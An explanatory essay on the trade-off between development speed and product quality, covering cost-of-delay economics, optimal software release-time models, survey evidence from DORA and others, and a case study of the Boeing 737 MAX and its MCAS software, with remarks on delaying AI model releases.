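# Speed versus quality in product development, and when delaying an AI release for safety is justified

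## What a delay costs and what it buys

Product development is the work of turning an idea into something other people can use. It leads up to a release (deployment), when the maker opens the product to people outside the team that built it. Development speed is the time from the decision to build to the release. Makers often delay a release to improve quality, meaning how well the product does what it should, including how rarely it fails or does harm. The cost of delay is what the maker, its users and everyone else lose for each week or month without the product.

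Aircraft makers, software firms and drug regulators have weighed speed against quality for decades. Companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, now face the same trade-off, and their choices can affect people who aren't their customers. Most of the tools for thinking about these choices are older than AI and come from factories, statistics and software testing.

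### Speed, waste and the two meanings of quality

A team can finish sooner by skipping checks or by removing waste, meaning time in which nobody improves the product or learns anything about it. *Time-To-Market Traps*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, supports deleting a step whose total cost outweighs its benefits, but argues that dropping steps arbitrarily saves no time in the end.

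Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), by Stefan Thomke and Donald Reinertsen, describes a large drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for the results of animal tests that took little more than a week to perform. The company judged the testing department by how fully it used its resources, so the department stayed busy and requests piled up. In the simplest model in queueing theory, with one server and random arrivals, the average time from request to result is the average length of the task divided by the share of capacity left idle. If the department is busy 85% of the time, the results of a one-week test take nearly seven weeks on average. At 98%, they take fifty weeks, and Reinertsen's surveys found that the average development manager keeps more than 98% of capacity in use. With spare capacity, the scientists would have received equally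 thorough results months earlier.

The handbook's *Time-To-Market Is Not Free* reasonably objects that if a team could move faster without giving anything up, it would already have done so. More speed must therefore make the product or its development more expensive, leave out features or tire the staff. The drug company is a partial answer, since the people who could have shortened the queue were not the people who suffered from it. But once a company has removed that kind of waste, it can go faster only by spending more money, dropping features or doing fewer checks.

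"Quality" also has more than one meaning. Juran, in *Juran on Quality by Design*, separated product features from freedom from deficiencies. Better features usually cost more, while fewer deficiencies usually save money because the company spends less on rework, which Juran put at about a third of all work in the United States. A product can be free of deficiencies and still lack the features buyers want. For example, a mimeograph machine that never broke down would find no buyers today because it cannot copy directly from an original. Whether haste lowers quality therefore depends on which meaning is intended. Performance generally takes time to add, but studies of manufacturing and software have often found low defect rates alongside short schedules. A safety delay is mostly about defects, since the company already has a model that performs and spends the extra weeks looking for the ways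 it fails or does harm.

### The two errors of a release decision

Whoever decides on a release can make two kinds of mistake: releasing something harmful or withholding something useful. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, and *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) applies the terms to public agencies. A space agency may launch a rocket that will fail or ground one that would have flown, and a safety regulator may approve an unsafe product or reject or delay a useful one. Delay belongs with the withholding errors because it is a temporary refusal, and the cost of delay is the value lost for each week it lasts.

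Changing the approval procedure alone tends to reduce one error, releasing bad products or rejecting good ones, while increasing the other. If a product must pass several reviewers in turn, fewer bad products get through, but so do fewer good ones. If any one reviewer's approval is enough, more of both get through. To reduce both errors at once, the decision-maker needs better information, which a delay for testing is supposed to provide.

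Wrongly withholding a product is much harder to notice than wrongly releasing one. If a new drug kills a child, the parents, doctors and reporters can trace the death to the drug, but if a child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the family may never learn that the drug existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds that complaints, lawsuits and medical review tend to correct a bad approval, while nothing similar draws attention to a good drug that was withheld. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the agency, said that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, and that hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count. The quotation comes from an advocacy piece, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, but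 Schmidt knew the agency firsthand.

Even the best-known estimate of the hidden harm from delaying a drug is weakly supported. William Wardell, a physician, calculated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but caution that it isn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they know of no one who has confirmed or refuted it.

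Agencies can be too slow to approve a product and companies too quick to release one because the same two errors, releasing a bad product and delaying a good one, affect them differently. An official takes the blame for a bad approval and loses nothing by waiting. A company loses sales every week it waits, and much of the harm from a bad release may fall on other people. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator demands a higher standard than the firm, which might be willing to sell a marginal drug for the profit.

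### The price of waiting

The cost of delay to the maker is at least partly measurable. According to the PDMA handbook, it can be less than $1,000 a day, or more than $1 million a day in pretax profit for major projects at large companies. Investors also react to delays. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), Hendricks and Singhal found that 101 firms lost an average of 5.25% of their market value, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, when they announced they would miss a promised launch date. Another study involving Singhal, reported by Dixon for Georgia Tech's College of Management, found an average fall of about 12%.

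These figures probably overstate the cost of the lost time itself. Missed dates often come from poor management or a shortage of resources, and announcing a delay reveals those problems too. In a thesis on S&P 500 companies, Mitchell found that a first delay reduces market value more than a later one. We would expect this if investors were reacting partly to the bad news about the firm. A company that chose to wait, and could show why, might lose less market value.

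### A formula for the release date

Around 1980 Goel and Okumoto, two researchers in software reliability, turned the choice into a calculation. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate it. Suppose that a program contains a faults and that testers find each remaining fault at the same rate, b per week. Discovery is quick at first and slows as faults run out. After T weeks the expected number found is

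m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT)).

A fault costs c1 to fix before release and c2, a larger sum, afterwards. Each week of testing costs c3. If the program stays in use long enough for every remaining fault to surface, the total expected cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T.

One more week of testing finds about ab·e^(−bT) faults, and each of them saves the difference c2 − c1. Testing is worth its price until that weekly saving has dropped to c3:

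ab·e^(−bT)·(c2 − c1) = c3.

Solving for T gives the cheapest release date:

T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3].

Suppose a program has 100 faults and b = 0.1 per week. Each fault costs $1,000 to fix before release and $10,000 after, and each week of testing costs $5,000. Then T* = 10 ln 18, or about 29 weeks. By then testers have found 94 of the faults, and the total cost is about $295,000, compared with $1 million for a release without testing. The table shows how T* changes when one cost changes at a time.

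| Case | c2 − c1 | c3 per week | Best date | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $9,000 | $5,000 | 28.9 weeks | 5.6 |
| Costly failures (c2 = $101,000) | $100,000 | $5,000 | 53.0 weeks | 0.5 |
| Delay also loses $1,000 a day | $9,000 | $12,000 | 20.1 weeks | 13.3 |
| Cheap patches (c2 = $2,000) | $1,000 | $5,000 | 6.9 weeks | 50 |

The gap between the two repair costs is eleven times as large in the second row as in the first, yet the best release date is only 24 weeks later. This is because the date depends on the logarithm of the gap, so each doubling adds the same seven weeks. Testers find roughly one fault every two weeks by week 29 and one every twenty weeks by week 53, so even when failures are very expensive, another week of testing soon costs more than it saves. The extra 24 weeks are still worthwhile, since they cost $120,000 in testing and save about $506,000 in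 later repairs.

The cheapest release date is also risky. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) models the probability that a program runs without failure for a given period after release as e raised to minus the number of faults expected to surface in that period. If users run into faults at the same rate as testers, the program has a 3% chance of running for its first ten weeks without a failure if released at week 29, compared with 73% if released at week 53.

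Awasthi and Chaudhary note that c3 can include a cost of delay, as in the third row. If that cost is high enough, the firm should skip testing. At $1 million a day, under the model, this firm should ship at once unless each escaped fault cost about $700,000 more to fix after release than before. If failures are ruinous compared with the program's usefulness, the best release date is the end of the program's life, which means the firm should never release it.

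### Sell first, fix later

The table's last row reflects a change that came with the internet. A software firm can now write one patch and send out copies for almost nothing, whereas a car maker that finds a defect must repair every car. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modeled a firm that chooses both its release date and its spending on patches in *Sell First, Fix Later*. The more the firm invests in patching, the earlier it can enter the market. Because a patch costs nearly the same for a thousand customers as for a million, the firm has reason to release a buggier product early and repair it later, when it has more customers.

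The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. An earlier release would let customers use the product sooner, but the seller presumably cannot capture all of that benefit in its price. The result depends on patches that work, and a bad patch can reach every customer at once. August, Dao and Kim point out that automatic updates are not always stable, and that some have crashed the machines they were supposed to repair.

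### What the formula leaves out

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions of the Goel-Okumoto model, including a constant rate of discovery for each fault and repairs that are instant and perfect. But some faults appear only in use, when customers do things that no tester thought of. Suppose that 20 of the 100 faults are like this. The best release date in the starting case moves only from week 28.9 to week 26.7, but the number of faults that reach users rises from under 6 to nearly 26. Further laboratory testing, however long, would not find those 20. In a staged release, the maker gives the product to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. This exposes such faults while they can harm only a few people. Users then do part of the testing, but that does not always justify an earlier release. August and Niculescu (2013) show that a vendor whose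 customers report more errors can sometimes do better by releasing later.

The formula also counts only the maker's costs. *Patching the Cloud* (2015) observes that a vendor bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software for its customers than when they run it themselves. People who are not customers may bear costs that no vendor pays. If a fault costs the maker $10,000 and society as a whole $101,000, the maker will want to release at week 29, but society would be better off with a release at week 53. However, the maker's c3 leaves out what users lose by waiting, and counting that loss would make society's best release date earlier than week 53.

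The cost c2 is the cost of a repair, so the model applies only to harm that can be repaired. Often a firm can do a rollback, withdrawing the release and restoring the earlier version. But if it releases an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, it cannot recall the copies. An average repair cost also describes a one-time disaster poorly, so some economists of AI use hazards, the chances of catastrophe in a month or at an advance in capability. Learning before acting is more valuable when harm is irreversible. Goel and Okumoto calculate the release date from estimates of a and b, but a sensible developer would keep revising those estimates and would wait longer if testing turned up something alarming.

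Finally, the model includes only one firm. Rivals raise the cost of delay, since customers may go to whoever ships first. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their model, the firm with the more valuable product always entered the market earlier than a monopolist would. The same pressure discourages caution among AI companies, especially when a finished AI model is awaiting release. Before reaching that point, many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require before the company uses or releases a model, but don't set a release date.

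## Whether faster development makes products worse

In the release-date formula, speed and quality trade off because every week cut from testing leaves more faults for users to find. Many writers on manufacturing and software disagree, arguing that the fastest producers are often the most careful. The views differ partly because the formula compares two release dates for one product, while most of the evidence against a trade-off compares fast teams with slow ones.

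### Free quality and hidden costs

In *Quality Is Free* (1979), Philip Crosby, who had managed quality at the conglomerate ITT, argued like Juran that preventing defects costs less than repairing them. He defined quality as conformance to requirements, which is close to Juran's freedom from deficiencies. The same reasoning applies to time. In *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan describe the argument for software, that higher quality reduces rework and so shortens the schedule.

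If a code review takes 100 hours and prevents 30 faults that would each have taken five hours to repair later, the team finishes 50 hours sooner and has a better product. If the review prevents only ten faults, it still improves the product but makes the project 50 hours longer. Preventing faults speeds up a project only when it saves more work than it takes, which may not be true of the last tests before a launch.

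In 1992 the marketing scholar Merle Crawford responded to the enthusiasm for speed with an article on the hidden costs of accelerated product development. *Accelerating the Innovation Process* (Ellwood, Grimshaw and Pandza, 2017) lists it alongside later warnings that managers who focus on speed may neglect other things. These costs are easy to miss because the weeks saved appear immediately on the project's schedule, while complaints and repairs come months later and are often charged to another department's budget.

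Both positions can be true, since some teams save time by making fewer mistakes and others by skipping tests. Researchers cannot distinguish these two kinds of team if they record only how long each project took.

### What studies of product development found

Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin pooled earlier studies in a 2013 meta-analysis, which also appears in Cankurtaran's *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*. They found a correlation of 0.31 between development speed and the success of new products, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Speed therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in success (0.31 squared). If speed and success both follow bell curves, about 60% of projects faster than the median are also more successful than the median, compared with 40% of slower projects.

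Success is broader than quality, however. The studies measured development costs, the timing of market entry, advantage over rival products, and sales and profits, and a mediocre product can do well on several of these because it arrived first. Technical quality is the measure closest to whether speed makes products worse, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Consequences of new product development speed* (2011), the conference version of the meta-analysis, found a positive link between speed and every operational outcome except technical quality. Ellwood and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2013 article as evidence that faster innovation goes with better technical quality. The meta-analysis is therefore much stronger evidence that fast developers tend to have successful products than that their products have fewer defects.

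The results also varied widely between studies. Sampling and measurement error explain only about 5% of the variation in the correlation between speed and overall success. Much depended on whether researchers chose companies at random, whether they measured speed in absolute or relative terms, and whether they asked one question about it or several. Some correlations that were significant in the full set of studies were not significant among studies that used certain methods. Only the link between speed and well-timed market entry was consistent across situations, as expected, since a company that develops quickly can more easily choose when to enter.

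Cankurtaran concludes that speed may help in some conditions and involve a trade-off in others, and advises managers to check their own divisions' records before starting a company-wide drive for speed. The data also cannot show whether faster development makes products more successful or whether companies that are good at developing products become fast as a result.

A correlation has another weakness, which is that it measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. Lukas and Menon (2004), in *New product quality*, looked for a curve. They sent questionnaires to marketing executives at 600 randomly chosen manufacturers of industrial goods in Germany, and defined quality as how well a new product met expectations of workmanship and reliability at its launch. Their regression included both speed and the square of speed:

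quality = a + b·speed − c·speed².

When b and c are positive, quality rises with speed up to b/(2c) and then falls. Lukas and Menon found this inverted U, with lower quality when development was very fast or very slow than when it was moderately paced. If they are right, speed would appear to improve quality in a sample of mostly slow firms and reduce it in a sample of mostly hasty ones, and a mixed sample might show no effect. This could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies.

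Lukas and Menon suggest that slow development harms quality because spare time leads to complacency and weak discipline. But a flawed design may also be the cause, since it tends to make a project late and the product poor. Hurrying such a project would not fix the design. The peak is also only an average across firms, so a manager cannot tell from it whether a particular project is too slow or too fast.

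The best support for Crosby's argument comes from software. In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 products developed by one large information technology firm. They rated the firm's methods on the Capability Maturity Model, a five-level scale that runs from improvised work at level 1 to continuous, measured improvement at level 5. They found that more mature methods were associated with higher quality. The methods took extra effort, but the higher quality saved more time and effort than the methods added, so development was faster and took less work overall.

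This is close to the mechanism in the code-review example. Studying a single firm removes many differences between companies, but the result may not apply elsewhere. Agrawal and Chari examined 37 level 5 projects in four organizations and found that most of the factors researchers had thought important for effort, quality and schedule mattered less there. Process maturity also takes years to build. Harter and colleagues measured the effect of a firm learning to work better, which is very different from launching a product earlier.

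### DORA's measures and the argument for small releases

The largest body of evidence on software teams comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. DORA measures throughput, the rate at which a team puts changes into use, and instability, which reflects how often releases go wrong. The first three measures in the table are for throughput and the last two are for instability.

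| Measure | What it records | Answers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code to running it in use | 24% under a day |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases | 23% at least daily |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad release | 57% under a day |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 38% of respondents above 16% |
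| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned repairs of bugs | 47% of respondents above 16% |

Lead time measures only the last part of development, so a team could have a lead time of an hour and still spend three years on a product.

Gene Kim, who worked on the surveys that preceded DORA, recalls in the report's foreword that software releases once involved hundreds of risky manual steps, so companies made them only about once a year. The 2013 research suggested that reliability required much smaller and more frequent releases. Suppose a team finishes one change a day and each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault. If the team saves up 100 changes for one large release, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Its engineers must then search all 100 changes for the fault, and some changes may also have interacted badly. If they release each change as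 they finish it, only one release in 100 fails on average, and they know immediately which change to inspect and roll back. Users also get changes about 50 days sooner on average.

The main benefit of releasing 100 changes one at a time, instead of all together, is that each failure is smaller and easier to repair, and the team can learn from it before writing the rest. Small releases do not automatically reduce the number of faults. Both schedules average one faulty change per 100, and the change fail rate drops from 63% to 1% largely because there are more releases to divide by.

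Every release also has a fixed cost, such as manual tests and approvals. If that cost is F, and each finished change loses w for every day it waits, then a team that finishes one change a day and releases n at a time pays

F/n + w(n − 1)/2

per day. The cheapest batch is n* = √(2F/w). With F at $10,000 and w at $50, the team should release 20 changes at a time. If automated testing reduces F to $100, it should release two at a time. A team that merely releases more often, without first making its releases cheaper to test, will either spend more on testing or test less.

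DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups. Two of the groups, each 20% of the sample, combined good throughput with low instability, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability "is a myth." These groups show that a team can be both fast and stable, but another 15% of the sample delivered stable, high-quality software slowly. DORA's example of speed without stability is a group whose throughput it elsewhere describes as low.

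### What AI coding tools changed

AI coding tools offer a partial test of these ideas because they quickly made one stage of the work much faster. DORA estimated in 2024 that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability. By 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. Harvey (2025) wrote in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput "but often at the cost of stability," which is hard to reconcile with calling the trade-off a myth.

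DORA found that unstable releases were associated with worse product performance and more burnout, and it found no evidence that AI adoption weakened these harms. This was a test of the argument that instability matters less for teams that release quickly because they can also repair quickly.

DORA's measure of AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how far they trust its output. People tend to trust tools that have worked for them, so some of the link between adoption and good results may be built into the measure. The link with instability is more convincing because this bias would tend to hide that link. Survey respondents can also misjudge their own speed, which DORA acknowledges by citing a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. AI tools slowed the developers in that study by 19%, yet the developers believed the tools had made them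 20% more efficient. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still make this mistake.

Records of actual work avoid that problem. CircleCI (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, analyzed about 28 million automated runs of its customers' tests and builds from September 2025. Average activity grew 59% in a year, but the median team's grew only 4%. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs. Thoughtworks, which sponsored the report, adds that the median team ran 15% more work on side branches, where developers try out changes, and 7% less on the main branch, the shared version that a team prepares for release. The success rate on main branches fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

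Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that CircleCI counts runs of this automated process, not releases or finished features. A failed run often means that a test caught a fault before it reached users. The falling success rate therefore suggests that developers are submitting more faulty or incompatible code, but it doesn't show that users are receiving worse products.

Much of the delay has moved to review. LinearB, which measures developers' productivity, examined 2.7 million proposed code changes at 253 organizations. ETN's Finnish article on the results, *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, reports that large changes made with AI were 2.6 times the size of large changes made without it, and that changes by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organizations, teams accepted 79% of agents'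 changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's changes. Reviewers thus face the large batches that DORA's method is meant to avoid. In an October 2026 JetBrains survey, teams that use AI similarly complained that the volume of changes slows reviews and makes reliability difficult to assess, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

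DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is mainly a guide to estimating costs and returns. It predicts that productivity will dip temporarily after a company adopts AI tools, partly because developers must check more generated code. The guide's sample calculation includes a $344,000 loss from extra downtime caused by a rise in the change fail rate from 5% to 6% (InfoQ, 2026). That rise is an assumption, so it adds nothing to the survey evidence.

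### Comparing teams and choosing a launch date

Good teams can be faster and more careful than bad ones even if rushing makes every team's product worse. In the starting case of the release-date formula, a team that found faults twice as fast would release at week 18 instead of week 29, with half as many faults left. Both the faster and the slower team would still leave fewer faults if they tested for another week.

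A small model shows how this can mislead a survey. Let a team's speed be its skill plus its haste, k + h, and its quality be its skill minus its haste, k − h. More haste then always means lower quality. But if skill and haste vary independently from team to team, the correlation between speed and quality is

r = (Var k − Var h)/(Var k + Var h),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much teams differ. The correlation is positive whenever teams differ more in skill than in haste. If the variance of skill were 1.9 times that of haste, r would be 0.31, the same as the figure for speed and success in the meta-analysis. A positive correlation is therefore compatible with a trade-off in every single team.

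Researchers can reduce this problem by following one team over time. DORA recommends comparing an application with its own past rather than with other teams' applications. Even then, a team that speeds up may also have hired better engineers or bought better tools. The most direct test would be to randomly assign extra weeks of testing to similar products and count the failures after release, but companies have little reason to delay finished products for an experiment.

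In the week before a launch, a team's skill, its tools and the design of its product are almost fixed, but it can still choose to release now, keep testing or begin with a few users. A slow team that releases sooner because the best teams do would be copying their schedule without the automated tests and easy repairs that make it safe. The comparisons between teams are useful much earlier, when a company decides what to invest in. If a full set of tests takes an hour instead of two weeks, the team can run it again after a late change with little delay.

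The surveys are also a poor guide to disasters. More than half of DORA's respondents usually restore service within a day, so most of the failures they count are brief and reversible. The change fail rate gives a short slowdown the same weight as a catastrophe, so CrowdStrike's faulty security update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, would count as one failed release.

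Suppose that a faster process halves a team's routine failures from 10% of releases to 5%, and that each failure costs $10,000. The team saves an average of $500 per release. If the same process raises the chance of a $100 million disaster from one in 100,000 releases to one in 10,000, the expected loss from disasters grows by $9,000 per release. The change fail rate would still fall by about half. The team also could not detect the danger from its own record, because even 1,000 releases without a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about three in 1,000.

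Small releases help against rare failures when the harm appears quickly, affects few people at first and can be undone. This applies only partly to a new AI model. Its developer can release it to small groups of users, but not as a series of small changes, because training can alter many behaviors at once. If one of those behaviors causes harm that a rollback can't undo, a low rate of routine failures in earlier releases is little reason to skip another week of testing.

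## The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for seventeen months before its first fatal crash, so counting failures in its first year would have suggested it was safe. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators then grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. Boeing had developed it under pressure to compete with a rival. Haste was only part of the cause of the crashes, though many people treat the case as proof that haste is deadly.

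The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

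### Why Boeing updated an old design

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that it said would improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft, due "toward the end of this decade." That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By the end of August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and five airlines had committed to 496 of the updated planes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites an industry analyst's estimate that the update would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion. The MAX entered service in May 2017,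 perhaps two or three years before a new design could have.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without flight simulator training. Some airlines had too few simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

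### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines farther forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Thrust from the engines tended to push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one maneuver that the FAA requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

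1. Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measured the angle of attack. MCAS used only one of them on each flight.
2. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could move the stabilizer back, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again.
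4. To stop this, the pilots had to recognize the problem and cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when the aircraft was flying at high speed and experiencing a certain G-force, as in a hard turn, so a false angle reading alone could not trigger it. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then let MCAS act at low speeds too and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A broken sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly when the aircraft was close to the ground.

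Angle-of-attack sensors stick out from the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and a fleet makes 1,000 flights a day. If the software relies on one sensor, it will activate falsely about every 100 days. If it acts only when both sensors agree, and they fail independently, the average wait is about 27,000 years. The real gain would be smaller, since ice can affect both sensors at once, but still very large. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a military tanker. It took data from at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

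The day before the first crash, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly installed faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. The captain's log entry did not mention the switches. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, concluded in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that nobody repaired the fault after this incomplete entry. On the aircraft's next flight, on October 29, 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The plane crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed all 157 people aboard.

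### The checks that would have caught the fault

Boeing had much of the necessary evidence years earlier. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and found the result "catastrophic." In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against him, an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. Participants in a meeting that month decided that MCAS needed no redesign or further flight testing. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques.

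Boeing did not run two checks that would probably have exposed the danger, though neither needed a new aircraft or years of extra work. After giving MCAS more power in 2016, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. It also never simulated all the effects of a bad sensor on the cockpit together. The Lion Air pilots had a shaking control column and false speed and altitude displays while the nose kept dropping.

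A third safeguard, an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft because of a software error. Boeing missed the error when it tested the software in July 2015, found it in August 2017, and planned to correct it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the error until after the first crash.

The release-date formula assumes that a company repairs every fault it finds, but Boeing's engineers had found this one and judged it harmless. Six more months of the same tests, with the same assumption about pilots, might not have changed the outcome.

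### Haste, error, concealment and delegation

Competition with Airbus explains why the MAX needed MCAS, since a new aircraft could have had room for larger engines, but not why MCAS used one sensor when the aircraft carried two. Boeing rated a false activation as too mild to require a backup because it expected pilots to react quickly. Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about the crew's response were "incorrect," as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and a company with plenty of time could have made the same mistake.

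Pressure to save time and money made the mistake harder to catch. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken anything. It is unclear whether those hours would have included a false MCAS activation. In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. They also kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" and told the committee that the team was supposed to be thorough as well as punctual.

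Rushed production was a separate problem. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, warned that schedule pressure was harming quality, and he later urged the head of the 737 program to halt production. Boeing continued to increase it. However, rushed work at Renton did not cause the false sensor reading on the Lion Air jet, because the bad sensor was a used part that a Florida repair shop had rebuilt.

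Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training is the clearest link between commercial pressure and the crashes. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact," and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, on the same day that managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

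Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. Its lawyers wrote that employees had repeatedly told regulators and airlines about the software, naming it and describing it as new. Boeing also said it had disclosed the software's expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version work in test flights. Pilots had to diagnose a system that their manuals did not explain, but Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly, not every detail of the system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted that Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, but found that the information was scattered and incomplete. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgment.

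Aircraft certification, which some people propose as a model for regulating AI, relies heavily on delegation. The FAA authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that a design follows the rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. It at first kept the safety analyses most relevant to MCAS, but delegated their final approval to Boeing in the last months before certification. At least four of the authorized employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure." Delegation weakens the higher standard that Carpenter and Ting expect of a regulator, because the people applying that standard work for the manufacturer.

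However, the FAA might have approved MCAS even without delegation. After the first crash, it reviewed its own certification work and found, in a draft, that Boeing had broken no rules. But an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a special review and noticed the danger. The agency has since done more of the certification work itself. When the FAA (2026) certified the MAX-7, the smallest version, after almost a decade, it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and safety assessments.

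### What the saved time cost

The grounding lasted from March 2019 to November 2020, more than half of the two or three years Boeing had saved by updating the 737. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, more than twice the $7 billion it had saved on development. Later estimates added about $60 billion in indirect losses, mainly from canceled orders.

Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the $19 billion loss equals the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 aircraft. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before the crashes, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. At 50 a month, the loss equals at least two years of profit. Delaying the MAX by several months to repair MCAS would have cost far less, even if Boeing had permanently lost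 every sale in those months.

Boeing did not know that the aircraft would crash. But even without counting the passengers' lives, avoiding the largest possible payment to Southwest, about $400 million, made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a $19 billion loss by less than about two percentage points.

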